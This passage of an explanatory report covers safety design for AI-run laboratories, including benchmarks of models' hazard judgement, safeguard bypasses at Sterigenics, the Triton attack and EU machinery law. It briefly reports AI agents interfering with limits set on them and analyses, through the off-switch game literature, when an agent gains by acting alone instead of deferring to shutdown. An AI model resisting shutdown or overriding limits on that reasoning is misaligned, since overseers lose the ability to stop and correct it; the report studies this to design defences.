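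The software then confirms that the result matches the request and releases the equipment. If a step fails, the transaction goes into an "aborted" state until the failure has been explicitly acknowledged and its cause analyzed. This prevents the kind of automatic retries that caused trouble at Genentech. If a person has to acknowledge the failure, the material must be able to sit until morning when a step fails overnight.

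Confirmation is valuable because a correct decision can still have the wrong result. *Labference* (2026) describes tests in which a robot controlled by a GPT model had to place the right weight on a balance. It chose correctly in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped weights. Software that assumed every attempt had succeeded would calculate the next step from the wrong total.

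The measurement used for confirmation can also mislead. *Safe-SDL* describes a case where an automated synthesis made an unwanted by-product with the same molecular mass as the intended product. The checking instrument measured mass, so it could not tell the two apart, and the system continued with the wrong material. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement.

An abort includes a "rollback", but Safe-SDL does not explain how to roll back a physical change. A robot arm can usually return to its previous position and a heater can cool down, but two mixed liquids cannot separate themselves, and a reaction may continue after the pump stops.

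*UniLabOS* (2025) describes a laboratory operating system that is Safe-SDL's main example. It also has a protocol called CRUTD, but its letters stand for create, read, update, transfer and delete. Rollback has a narrower meaning in UniLabOS. When the system moves liquid between containers, it updates its inventory only after the devices, and sensors where available, confirm the move. If they do not, it rolls back the record and reports an error.

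This prevents the software from recording a transfer that never happened, but it can also erase the record of one that partly happened. Suppose a pump is meant to move 10 millilitres but jams after 6. If the software restores the earlier record, the inventory will show all the liquid in its original bottle, although 6 millilitres are in the reactor. A second attempt would bring the total to 16 millilitres. It is safer to record the amount as "unknown", which blocks further additions until a person or instrument has measured the contents.

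*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, an October 2026 paper by an overlapping group, deals with the problem more directly. It proposes that each device's software label irreversible operations as "non-compensable". The laboratory could then require a higher level of approval for them or forbid automatic retries. For reversible operations, the system would record a recovery only after verifying it. With these labels, the scheduler would have a warning before a step such as mixing that it cannot be undone. That is the time to decide whether a failure should lead to cooling, dilution, disposal or waiting.

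### Handing control back to people who have gone home

Safe-SDL also sets out how much freedom an AI system should have.

| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advises | Control everything |
| 1 | Carries out approved steps | Approve each step |
| 2 | Carries out experiments | Watch continuously |
| 3 | Works alone within strict limits | Stand by |
| 4 | Works alone for long periods | Check periodically |
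| 5 | Works independently | Nothing; the designers consider this level unachievable at present |

A system has to qualify for each higher level. To move from level 2 to level 3, it typically needs hundreds of successful operations without an incident. This requirement is sensible, but it is a weak statistical test. A system with a 1 per cent chance of an incident in each operation would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 without one (0.99^300). At that rate, a laboratory performing 1,000 operations a week would have about ten incidents in that time. Hundreds of easy operations also reveal little about how the system would handle a rare and dangerous one.

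After a safety incident or a broken limit, the system automatically drops to a lower level. It can start moving up again only after people have found the cause and verified a fix. This works well during the day, when a scientist can take over. At 3 am, when the building is empty and the scientist may be asleep, a drop from level 3 to level 2 would require someone to watch continuously, and a drop to level 1 would require someone to approve every step.

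Changing the level therefore does not by itself put the laboratory in a safe state. The system needs another rule for the hours before anyone arrives, such as starting nothing new while continuing to cool the mixture. It must also keep its permission to cool after it is demoted. If a level 1 system needed approval for every command, it might be unable to increase the cooling just after an incident showed that the mixture needed it.

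### An illustration and four other experiments

*Safe-SDL* contains a long section on validation but no test of the complete framework. The paper analyses other systems, defines measures such as the incident rate and the time from hazard to response, and leaves results from real use to later versions.

Safe-SDL starts with LabSafety Bench, a test that asks AI models to identify hazards and choose safe responses in laboratory scenarios. It reports, without giving scores, that models often missed hazards, and concludes that a laboratory cannot rely on the model's own judgement. This conclusion is reasonable and supports the need for independent checks, but it doesn't show that the proposed checks work. Testing the framework would require sending it both dangerous and harmless commands and counting how many of each it blocked.

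*Safe-SDL* gives a timeline in which an AI system submits a request to add a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, and the kernel rejects the request. The AI system then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the reaction stays within its limits. *Safe-SDL* calls this a "documented intervention" and connects it with UniLabOS, but does not name the reaction, date or laboratory.

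None of the four case studies in *UniLabOS* matches that timeline. They cover a liquid-handling robot, a two-step synthesis that made 5.3 grams of product, a battery-electrolyte facility and a device that splits water with electricity. The two projects share several institutions, so the timeline may come from unpublished work. Without a record of the run, the timeline is best read as an illustration of how the framework should behave.

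In a small test of lost contact at the electrolyte facility, the researchers disconnected the computer that ran the battery assembly station. When its heartbeat signal stopped, the central scheduler paused the tasks that depended on that station and let the separate mixing station continue. After reconnection, the two computers reconciled their records before work resumed. Pausing only the affected tasks avoids unnecessary stops, but the researchers do not say what the disconnected station was doing or whether it held anything that could spoil.

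When a laboratory running UniLabOS loses its connection to the cloud, the local computer by default continues through the tasks already in its queue. Emerald, by contrast, holds back a suspended customer's waiting experiments. Continuing keeps the laboratory productive, but the queue can contain steps that somebody would have cancelled if they could have reached it.

In the water-splitting experiment, the system responded to a fault by reducing the load. Dissolved impurities in the water rose to 1,965 parts per million, which could have damaged the catalyst. The system switched from a fixed current of 1.5 amps to a fixed voltage, and the current fell to about 0.69 amps. The system returned to normal after the water quality recovered. This is a good example of a safe state between full operation and off, though the danger was to a catalyst and the sensor measured it directly.

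### How newer models score

More recent benchmarks show more clearly how much a laboratory could rely on a model's own judgement. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The models answered multiple-choice questions, then identified hazards and planned 164 tasks in their own words. Depending on the danger, the correct response was to proceed, check first, stop and alert someone, or refuse. The last column of the table gives accuracy on the tasks that called for stopping or refusing.

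| | Multiple choice, per cent | Safety score in own words, per cent | Accuracy on the most dangerous tasks, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 72.1 |

The models did much worse when they had to find the hazard themselves, as they would in a laboratory, than when they could choose from a list. GPT-5.2 had a higher overall safety score than the older GPT-4o but was slightly less accurate on the most dangerous tasks. GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage, because Sun and colleagues used it to generate many of the tasks.

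*LabOPBench* (October 2026) covers later models and gives each model two scores. On experiment safety, GPT-5.5 scored 42.9 and 50.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.3 and 40.5. The safety part has only 21 questions, so one answer changes a score by almost five points. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the lower scores do not mean models have become worse.

Neither set of results includes the newest models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, which may score considerably higher. Even a high score would not show whether a model acts on what it knows when it is controlling real equipment. *BEAKER* (2026), a chemistry-laboratory benchmark from November, warns against using its results to certify a model for autonomous work or to replace human supervision.

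### From a filter to a gate

The designs that followed Safe-SDL mostly accept or reject an action instead of adjusting it. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a gate that checks whether a command is well formed, fits the current stage of the experiment, and is physically possible. For example, the gate stops a robot from picking up a pH meter while it is holding a test tube. As in the Toronto systems, each refusal comes with a reason.

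*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* turns Safe-SDL into such a gate and adds a monitor that runs independently of the AI model. The monitor keeps running while the laboratory waits for a reaction to finish. It tracks the temperature, the force of the robot's grip or contact, and the robot's distance from glassware. It divides each remaining margin by a fixed scale to make them comparable, then acts on the smallest. With a ceiling of 80 °C and a scale of 10 °C, a reading of 76 °C gives a margin of 0.4. If the distance margin is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.1, the monitor blocks pending actions even though the temperature margin is above the threshold.

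A lost heartbeat or an outdated safety reading also makes the system block pending actions and start a safe response that people have configured for the equipment. This is closer to a fail-safe default than the original filter, which needs a current reading to calculate anything. The safe response still has to suit the material. The paper's sample description of a heater uses "set safe temperature" as its rollback, and somebody has to choose that temperature for each experiment.

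The group has built basic control software but has not finished safety tests on hardware. Its planned tests include faults such as slipping grips, lost communication and overheating. They would measure how many dangerous actions the gate stops, how many normal ones it blocks by mistake, and how long the laboratory takes to reach a safe state, none of which are in the original proposal.

Google researchers have tested part of the idea in a working laboratory. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, which draws on Safe-SDL's operational design domains. VERID keeps a digital copy of a pipetting robot and its surroundings, including the volume in every well. Before the robot runs a block of commands, VERID tries them on the copy and rejects any that would, for example, overflow a well or draw from an empty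 one.

In one experiment, an agent based on Gemini 4 Argon planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough. The simulation rejected the move because the row of tips was 72.0 millimetres long and the trough only 71.2, so the agent switched to seven tips for mixing. Later, a communication failure interrupted the run on the last of four dyes. VERID still had a record of the completed work, so the agent continued from the fault without repeating the first three. Delley and colleagues do not explain how the system established whether the interrupted command had taken effect. The experiment used coloured water, so a mistake would have done little harm.

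The new plan also caused an error that the simulation had not predicted. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside seven of the tips, which then delivered about 40 per cent too much dye. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, so it looked like the faulty one. The agent found the cause by leaving a different tip dry and seeing the discrepancy move with it. The simulation tracked volumes and container shapes but not films of liquid on plastic, so the plan passed the simulation and was mechanically safe, but it gave the wrong measurements.

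## Bypassed and attacked stop mechanisms: Sterigenics 2004 and Triton 2017

Checks like those in Safe-SDL and VERID protect a laboratory only while people leave them in place. Workers in a hurry often bypass safeguards, and intruders have attacked safety systems. At a sterilisation plant in California in 2004, staff used a password to skip a safety step they thought was unnecessary, and a steriliser exploded. At a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017, intruders installed malware in the system meant to shut the plant down in an emergency.

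### A password for skipping the gas washes

The Sterigenics plant in Ontario, a city east of Los Angeles, sterilised medical products such as syringes and catheters with ethylene oxide, a toxic and highly explosive gas. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006), operators loaded the products into one of eight steel chambers. A computer then created a vacuum, let in the gas to a concentration of about 40 per cent, and later pumped the mixture out to a scrubber that removed the ethylene oxide.

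This first evacuation removed only about 60 per cent of the ethylene oxide. The computer then ran several "gas washes", letting in nitrogen or air and pumping it out again. After the washes, an operator opened the chamber door about six inches, which also opened a vent at the back. The vent led to an oxidiser, a device with an open flame that destroyed the last traces of the gas. Venting to the flame was safe only if very little gas was left.

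There were two ways to end a cycle early. Operators could press an abort button, which made the computer pump out the gas and carry out the washes. The other way, advancing the cycle to completion, skipped the washes and required a manager's password.

At about 1.30 am on 19 August 2004, the computer reported that gas had failed to enter chamber 7. Operators pressed the abort button, which worked as intended, and removed the products. In the morning, two maintenance technicians tested the empty chamber with about 4 pounds of gas and found nothing wrong, so they ran a final calibration cycle with 125 pounds. That also went well. They were eager to get the chamber back into service, so they asked the maintenance supervisor if they could skip the washes.

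The technicians and the supervisor believed that the washes only removed gas the products had absorbed, and that an empty chamber therefore did not need them. The supervisor gave one technician the password. Minutes later, the technician opened the door to its venting position with about 50 pounds of gas still inside. (The CSB's timeline gives 40 pounds, but removing 60 per cent of 125 leaves 50.) The concentration was about 18 per cent, and ethylene oxide can explode in air at 2.6 per cent. Gas alarms near the door went off, but too late for anyone to shut down the oxidiser. Its flame ignited the gas and flashed back through the duct, and the chamber exploded.

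The blast tore off both chamber doors, each weighing more than 4,000 pounds, and threw one about 75 feet. Flying glass from the control room windows cut four workers, three of whom went to hospital and were home the same day. Three to seven people normally worked in the sterilisation area during a shift, but by luck nobody was there. The explosion disrupted the plant's operations for nine months.

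### Why the other safeguards did not help

Inflated seals and pressure sensors kept the chamber door from opening at the wrong time, but the password overrode both. The sensors could not have detected the danger anyway, because they measured pressure, not the concentration of ethylene oxide. After the technicians skipped the washes, they had no instrument to check whether the gas was still in the chamber.

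The CSB interviewed ten employees, and only the managers and senior engineers understood that the first evacuation left a dangerous amount of gas. A training session in 1997 had covered this, but the supervisor joined the company later. Senior managers had assumed that he knew enough to use the password unsupervised. The technicians asked for a second opinion, but the person they asked shared their misunderstanding. Approval by a second person adds little protection if neither person has a measurement to check.

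The plant's original owner had analysed its hazards in 1993. The analysis included a door opening with gas inside, but listed the consequence as "no effect" because automated controls would prevent harm. The analysts had assumed the safeguard would work when they assessed what would happen if it failed. In 1997, an operator at a sister plant in Los Angeles opened a chamber mid-cycle and caused an explosion. Company investigators recommended better interlocks and monitoring at every site, but officials thought the automated doors in Ontario made a similar accident impossible.

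The CSB recommended that Sterigenics install safeguards such as gas monitors connected to alarms and interlocks, and devices to detect an explosion and limit the damage. It also called for better hazard analysis, a safer control room and proper training for everyone with a password. In *CSB Issues Final Report in 2004 Explosion at Sterigenics International Facility* (2006), board member John Bresland said such plants needed several layers of protection so that "a single mistake" would not cause an explosion. Managers had told investigators that no accurate and safe gas monitor existed, but the CSB found one on the market. Sterigenics also already had its own device on some sterilisers, though not on chamber 7.

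A gas monitor would have been the most useful of these measures because it responds to the hazard, whatever the staff believe. But the CSB did not specify whether a password should be able to override it. An automated laboratory has to decide this for its own interlocks. It also has to ensure that every command for ending a run early leaves the materials safe, because an agent told to get an instrument back into service could choose "complete" over "abort" for the same reason the technicians did.

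### How often people bypass safeguards

The technicians at Sterigenics were dealing with a fault, which is when workers are most likely to bypass a safeguard. In *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, presents a survey of 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022. On average, respondents estimated that people bypassed safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, 17.2 per cent temporarily and 10 per cent permanently. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because it also endangers people who do not know about it.

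When asked which tasks led to bypassing most often, 63 per cent of respondents chose troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52 per cent setting up and adjusting machines, and 51 per cent repairs. Workers doing these jobs often need to watch the machine move at close range, which gives them a reason to defeat the guard if the machine has no safe mode for that.

An earlier survey, reported in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), asked directly about motives and received 940 responses about the metalworking industry. Of the reasons people gave, 43 per cent concerned time: working faster, pressure to perform or raising production. Respondents estimated that just under 37 per cent of protective devices were out of action at least some of the time. In the newer survey, the estimate for wood and metalworking companies was 39.6 per cent of machines.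 Because the earlier estimate covers devices and the newer one covers machines, they cannot establish a trend, but they give little sign of a large improvement in that industry.

About half of the respondents to the newer survey had come across a case in which a superior knew about the bypass. Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that it affected 33 per cent of machines, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere, and they were about twice as likely to report an accident caused by it. This is only a correlation, and pressure to produce could explain both the tolerance and the accidents. The figures are also estimates from volunteers, many of whom probably had an interest in the subject.

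EUROGIP's *handling of machine safety devices in question* (2022) puts injuries from bypassed safety devices in Germany at about 10,000 a year, some of them fatal. Most people working on an affected machine know about the bypass, but few feel they are in greater danger, according to DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021).

In the newer survey, 45 per cent of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as interlocked doors, but 15 per cent said the same of devices such as light barriers. DGUV says this is because people find light barriers less of a hindrance. Laboratory staff are therefore less likely to bypass interlocks if they can clear a jam without doing so, for example in a mode that lets the robot move slowly while someone holds an enabling switch.

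In a laboratory run by software, a person can bypass a safeguard by editing a number, as someone in Toronto did by raising the injection limit outside the approval process. An edit like that is harder to spot than a magnet taped to a door switch.

### Triton

Workers who bypass a guard usually want the machine to keep running, but the intruders who attacked a petrochemical plant in 2017 wanted control of its safety instrumented system, which could shut the plant down in an emergency. US officials have not named the plant, but E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* identifies it as the Petro Rabigh complex in Saudi Arabia.

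The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that the intruders first got into the company's computer network, then moved to the network that ran the plant, and then to the safety system. There they installed malicious software now known as Triton, which gave them complete remote control of the safety system.

The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the intruders wanted the plant to be able to run unsafely "while appearing to be operating normally". Triton's makers intended to send the kind of false safety signal that the driver's legs sent by accident at Waterfall. But their software contained errors, and using it in June and August 2017 caused two automatic emergency shutdowns. Several safety controllers had detected an anomaly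 and put the plant into a safe state.

Investigators looking into the shutdown found the software and signs of the intruders. Evidently no one had removed the intruders after the June incident, since they were able to attack again in August. After August, they got back into a file server and collected information on how the plant had responded.

The plant was shut for more than a week, according to a UK sanctions notice published by the Isle of Man Government. The notice describes the shutdown as apparently inadvertent and says the intended consequences could have included an explosion. None of the official accounts mentions injuries.

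Schneider Electric, which made the safety system, released a corrected version in June 2018. In October 2020, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute for its connection with Triton (RFE/RL, *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*). In March 2022, the Department of Justice unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, and Britain also sanctioned the institute. Prosecutors allege that the group also tried and failed to break into a US company in 2018. Gladkikh is presumed innocent unless a court convicts him.

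The plant was partly lucky, because more carefully written malware might not have caused a fault. But it also helped that the safety controllers stopped the plant by default when they detected an internal fault. RoBridge, which supervises the Toronto group's chemistry robot, leaves an experiment alone when the experiment's status is unknown, which would be a poor rule for a refinery.

### Keeping a stop mechanism out of reach

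The safety system at the Saudi plant had a different function from the normal controls, but intruders could reach it through the same networks. The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks. If other computers need data from a safety system, it should pass through a one-way gateway, which does not let commands back in. Computers used to program the safety system should connect to nothing else. The controllers should be kept in locked cabinets, and staff should regularly check who holds the keys that allow reprogramming. An alarm should appear on operators' screens whenever a controller can be reprogrammed.

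In a laboratory, the same separation would let an AI agent read a gas sensor or reactor temperature but not change the limit that triggers a stop. The agent needs the readings to plan its work, but it does not need write access to the safety controller.

A hard-wired trip gives stronger protection because it has no program to alter. If a thermal cut-out opens a heater's circuit at a set temperature, neither an intruder on the network nor an agent can raise that temperature remotely, although a person with a screwdriver can. The fixed setting is inconvenient in a laboratory where one experiment needs 60 °C and the next 200 °C. A hard-wired limit can protect the oven and the building, but a lower limit for a particular mixture usually has to be in software or set by hand before each run.

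Another defence is to treat signs of tampering as a fault. When DGUV asked what would best prevent bypassing, 72 per cent of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards", more than any other measure. These include control systems that detect when someone has defeated a safeguard. For example, if a door switch has read "closed" all day but workers have reloaded the machine 40 times, the reading is probably false. A controller can also compare its program with a digital fingerprint of the approved version and stop the process if they differ.

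Regular testing finds forgotten bypasses and worn-out parts. A useful test covers the whole path from the sensor to the valve or relay, and someone has to confirm that the valve actually moved. Checking the safety system's reported status is a much weaker test, because an intruder who controls the system can falsify it.

Some bypasses are legitimate, since staff may need to disconnect a sensor to test it while the process runs. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, therefore allows a bypass if someone authorises and logs it, the operator sets a time limit, and other measures keep the process safe in the meantime.

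A time limit would have made no difference at Sterigenics, where the explosion came minutes after the override. Time limits are meant to address the permanent bypasses on a tenth of German machines. The requirement for other protective measures might have helped, since someone would have had to explain how they would know that the gas was gone. In a laboratory left unattended overnight, it is better for a bypass to expire before staff go home. If it expires at 2 am while the sensor is still disconnected, the safeguard will stop the run with nobody there.

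### A stop that an attacker can trigger

If tampering stops the process, anyone who can tamper with it can stop it. Triton's makers apparently did not want a shutdown, but an extortionist or a rival might, and a laboratory can lose months of work if its cultures die. Repeated false stops could do more lasting damage by persuading staff to disconnect the tamper detector. An attacker who wanted the detector disconnected might only need to trigger enough false stops.

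Process industries generally accept the first of these costs because losing a week's production is better than an explosion. This reasoning is convincing for a plant with a well-designed shutdown sequence, but less convincing for a laboratory if "stop" means cutting the power to everything, including freezers and exhaust fans.

A gradual response would be more useful. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Industrial Control Systems Security* (2015) recommends that systems degrade in steps, from normal automatic operation to emergency operation with more human involvement, then to manual operation. A laboratory may have nobody to take over at night, so it would need different steps. If it detected signs of tampering, it could call someone in, refuse new experiments and block the agent's commands, while separate controls kept the cooling and ventilation running.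 An attacker could still delay the work, but would find it harder to destroy the samples or cause an accident.

Plants also reduce false stops by using several sensors and stopping only when a majority raise the alarm. Suppose each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on a given night. With one sensor, the laboratory stops needlessly about once in 100 nights. With three independent sensors, at least two of which must raise the alarm, that falls to about once in 3,400 nights. This also makes a missed hazard less likely, because one failed sensor cannot prevent a stop. But an intruder who can alter all three sensors in the same way can still control the result.

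### The off-switch game

Researchers and AI companies have reported that AI agents interfered with limits people set on them. Locks and separate networks make such interference harder. Some theorists have also studied whether an agent could have its own reason to leave its off switch alone.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what the person values but is uncertain what that is.

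Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot asks first, a well-informed person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot gains 4 by leaving the person in control.

The result does not depend on these numbers. If U is the unknown value of the action, acting is worth the average of U. Asking is worth the average of max(U, 0), because the person replaces every negative outcome with zero. Asking is therefore never worth less than acting, or less than the zero the robot would get by switching itself off.

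This assumes that the person knows whether the action is good, answers in time and chooses correctly, that asking has no downside, and that switching off does no harm. Any of these assumptions may be false in an unattended laboratory. The table shows the same example with the assumptions changed.

| Situation | Acting at once | Asking first |
|---|---|---|
| The person always answers and is always right | 2 | 6 |
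| The person is wrong one time in five | 2 | 4 |
| The person is wrong two times in five | 2 | 2 |
| The person answers half the time, and silence means "off" | 2 | 3 |
| The person answers a quarter of the time, and silence means "off" | 2 | 1.5 |
| The person always answers correctly, but switching off costs 5 | 2 | 4 |
| The person answers a quarter of the time, and switching off costs 5 | 2 | −2.75 |

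The last row is closest to a laboratory at night with a reaction that is dangerous to abandon. An agent that reasoned only in this way would prefer to act alone. Part of the problem is that silence leads to "off". If silence instead led to a hold that kept the material stable without any loss, asking would be worth 1. That is still less than 2, so the agent would need some other reason to wait, such as an interlock that forces it to.

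Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that the robot's incentive to defer depends on both its uncertainty and the person's judgement. In this example, where switching off has no downside and the person always answers, asking is better only if the person is wrong less often than the action turns out to be bad. A robot that is 60 per cent confident in the action should therefore defer to a person who is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time, while one that is 99 per cent confident should defer only to a person who is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

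Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, bases an objection on this in *Problem of fully updated deference*. A robot that keeps learning what people want becomes less uncertain, so it gains less from asking. In the example, raising its confidence from 60 to 99 per cent cuts the benefit of asking a perfect judge from 4 to 0.1. This would be harmless if the robot's confidence were justified, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where it is not.

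The robot may also know things that the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot can then do better by avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome. Suppose the robot can read a sensor that shows whether an action is good, but the person knows only the odds. The person would approve every request, for an average value of 2, while the robot could get 6 by deciding for itself. Supervisors of an automated laboratory are often in this position, because the software receives thousands of readings that they never look at. Giving them some of those readings may not help, because the paper also finds that limited communication can sometimes make the robot defer less.

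*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) objects that the argument for deferring assumes programmers have correctly described the range of things people might value. If they haven't, the robot can become confident in the wrong goal and treat a shutdown command as uninformative. Carey argues for systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified part works correctly. In a laboratory, that part could be a relay, on a circuit the agent cannot reach, that cuts power to the heater but leaves the cooling pump running.

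## What European law asks of machines that lose power, connection or supervision

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), or Machinery Regulation, will require manufacturers who sell machines in Europe to plan for lost network connections as well as power cuts. It replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation mostly describes results that a machine must achieve and leaves the method to the manufacturer. It does not prescribe particular devices, such as a relay that cuts off a heater but leaves the cooling pump running. A second law, the AI Act, covers some AI systems, but amendments in July 2026 postponed its rules for high-risk systems and changed how it applies to machinery.

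### Which laboratory machines count

The regulation defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, that have a drive system and are joined for a specific purpose. Robot arms and liquid handlers fit this definition. The list of exempt electrical products includes office machines and computers but not laboratory instruments.

The regulation also exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A rig that a doctoral student builds for one series of experiments probably qualifies. A commercial liquid handler that stays on the bench for years does not, even if the laboratory only does research. The regulation doesn't define "temporary", so it is less clear whether the exemption covers a home-built self-driving laboratory that has run for three years.

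A laboratory can also become a manufacturer without selling anything. The recitals (explanatory notes) of the original *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) confirm that people who build machinery for their own use have a manufacturer's duties and must meet the requirements before they first use it. Several machines count as one if they are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". A laboratory that puts a robot arm, a liquid handler and an incubator under one controller may therefore have made a new machine. The laboratory would then have to assess the risks of the combination, write the technical documentation and attach the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules.

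Changing an existing machine, even just its software, can have the same effect if the original manufacturer did not foresee the change, the change makes the machine more dangerous, and the machine needs significant new protection as a result.

### Faults, power cuts and lost connections

Under the Machinery Regulation, neither a fault in a machine's control system nor an error in its logic may lead to a hazardous situation. The same goes for an interruption of the power supply or network connection, a fluctuation in either, and the moment when it comes back. The 2006 directive's version of this rule mentioned only power. In all these cases, manufacturers have to pay particular attention to six points:

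- The machine must not start unexpectedly.
- Its settings must not change in an uncontrolled and dangerous way.
- Nothing may prevent it from stopping after it has received a stop command.
- It must not drop or throw a moving part or anything it is holding.
- Nothing may impede the stopping of moving parts, whether automatic or manual.
- Its protective devices must keep working or trigger a stop.

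None of this requires a machine to stop when it loses its connection. The manufacturer can design it to stop, hold its position or finish the current step, provided nobody is in danger. That flexibility is sensible, since automatic shutdown would be wrong for a reactor that needs cooling. But the manufacturer makes the choice, and knows the machine much better than the experiment. The regulation does require protection against fires and explosions caused by substances a machine uses, so a reactor's manufacturer has to consider what happens when the cooling pump loses power. The manufacturer can do this for the intended use and foreseeable misuse, but not for every mixture an AI agent might choose two years later.

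The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a machine has not necessarily broken these rules if a power cut ruins a month's supply of a harmless enzyme. A thawing sample of a dangerous microbe is different because it could infect someone, and biosafety rules on containment would also apply.

European law normally requires a person to restart a stopped machine deliberately, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no danger.

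### Tampering and emergency stops

Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could cause danger, so manufacturers are now partly responsible for protecting against attacks like Triton. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

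Neither operators nor the machine may change settings or rules if the change could be dangerous, including while the machine is learning. The law would therefore prohibit giving an AI agent the ability to raise a robot's speed limit in a room where people work. Machines whose behaviour evolves must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times.

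The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines, except those that are hand-held or where it would not reduce the risk. The device must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and releasing it must not restart the machine. An emergency stop that also switched off a reactor's essential cooling would therefore be poor design in law as well as in engineering. Where machines work together, the stop must also halt related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running, but an exhaust fan that protects people can stay on. Emergency stops must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

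### Extra rules for robots that move around

Another chapter covers machines that move while working or travel between fixed work locations. It clearly applies to a wheeled robot that carries plates between instruments. It does not apply to a robot arm bolted to a bench, and whether it applies to an arm that slides along a rail is debatable.

The regulation introduces a supervisory function for machines that drive themselves, a remote link through which a person receives information and alerts. The supervisor may only order the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. These orders must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders.

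Under the Machinery Regulation, such a machine must be unable to operate while its supervisory function is inactive. This is the closest the regulation comes to a fail-safe default for lost supervision. But it describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so the supervisor need not watch constantly. The rule appears to be satisfied as long as the link is active, even if the supervisor is asleep. It also applies only "where relevant", so people could dispute which robots need the function.

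Remote-controlled mobile machines have a stricter default, similar to a watchdog timer. They must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if no "validation signal" arrives within a specified time. The regulation doesn't set that time. With a two-second limit, a robot moving at one metre a second could travel two metres before it began to brake. The rule is written for a human driver, so it is unclear whether it covers a robot that takes orders from an AI agent.

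| Requirement | Robot fixed to a bench | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|
| No danger from a fault, power cut or lost connection | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against tampering | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency stop | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, but separate rules govern stopping its travel |
| Automatic stop when the validation signal is missing | No | If remote-controlled |
| Active supervisory function | No | If autonomous, where relevant |
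| An enclosed zone, obstacle detection or both | No, but the general rules on guards apply | If autonomous |

European law therefore does not specifically require a heartbeat or an equivalent for the fixed robot, but its manufacturer may still need one to meet the general rule on lost connections.

### When an AI safety function needs an outside assessor

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but some products need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have approved for this work. The Machinery Regulation always requires one for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also requires one when such a system is built into a machine, though the notified body then assesses only that system. One example would be a camera system that keeps learning from its images and slows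 a robot arm when it recognises a person.

The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or it could also cover models that learned during development and have not changed since. Even on the narrower reading, a system that detects people is on a second list, for which manufacturers can assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially recognised as a way to meet the law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August that none on AI were yet available under the regulation. Makers of unchanging vision systems may therefore need a notified body anyway, at least for now.

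An AI planner that only decides which plate to move next does not normally perform a safety function, so it would not trigger this requirement. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as an engineering reason to leave protection to simpler devices that the planner cannot access.

### Is a file of limits a safety component?

TNW argues that a Model Hardware Standard file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so whoever writes one may be creating a regulated safety component. The Machinery Regulation partly supports this. A safety component can be digital, and a safety function is one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A speed limit that protects people can meet that definition.

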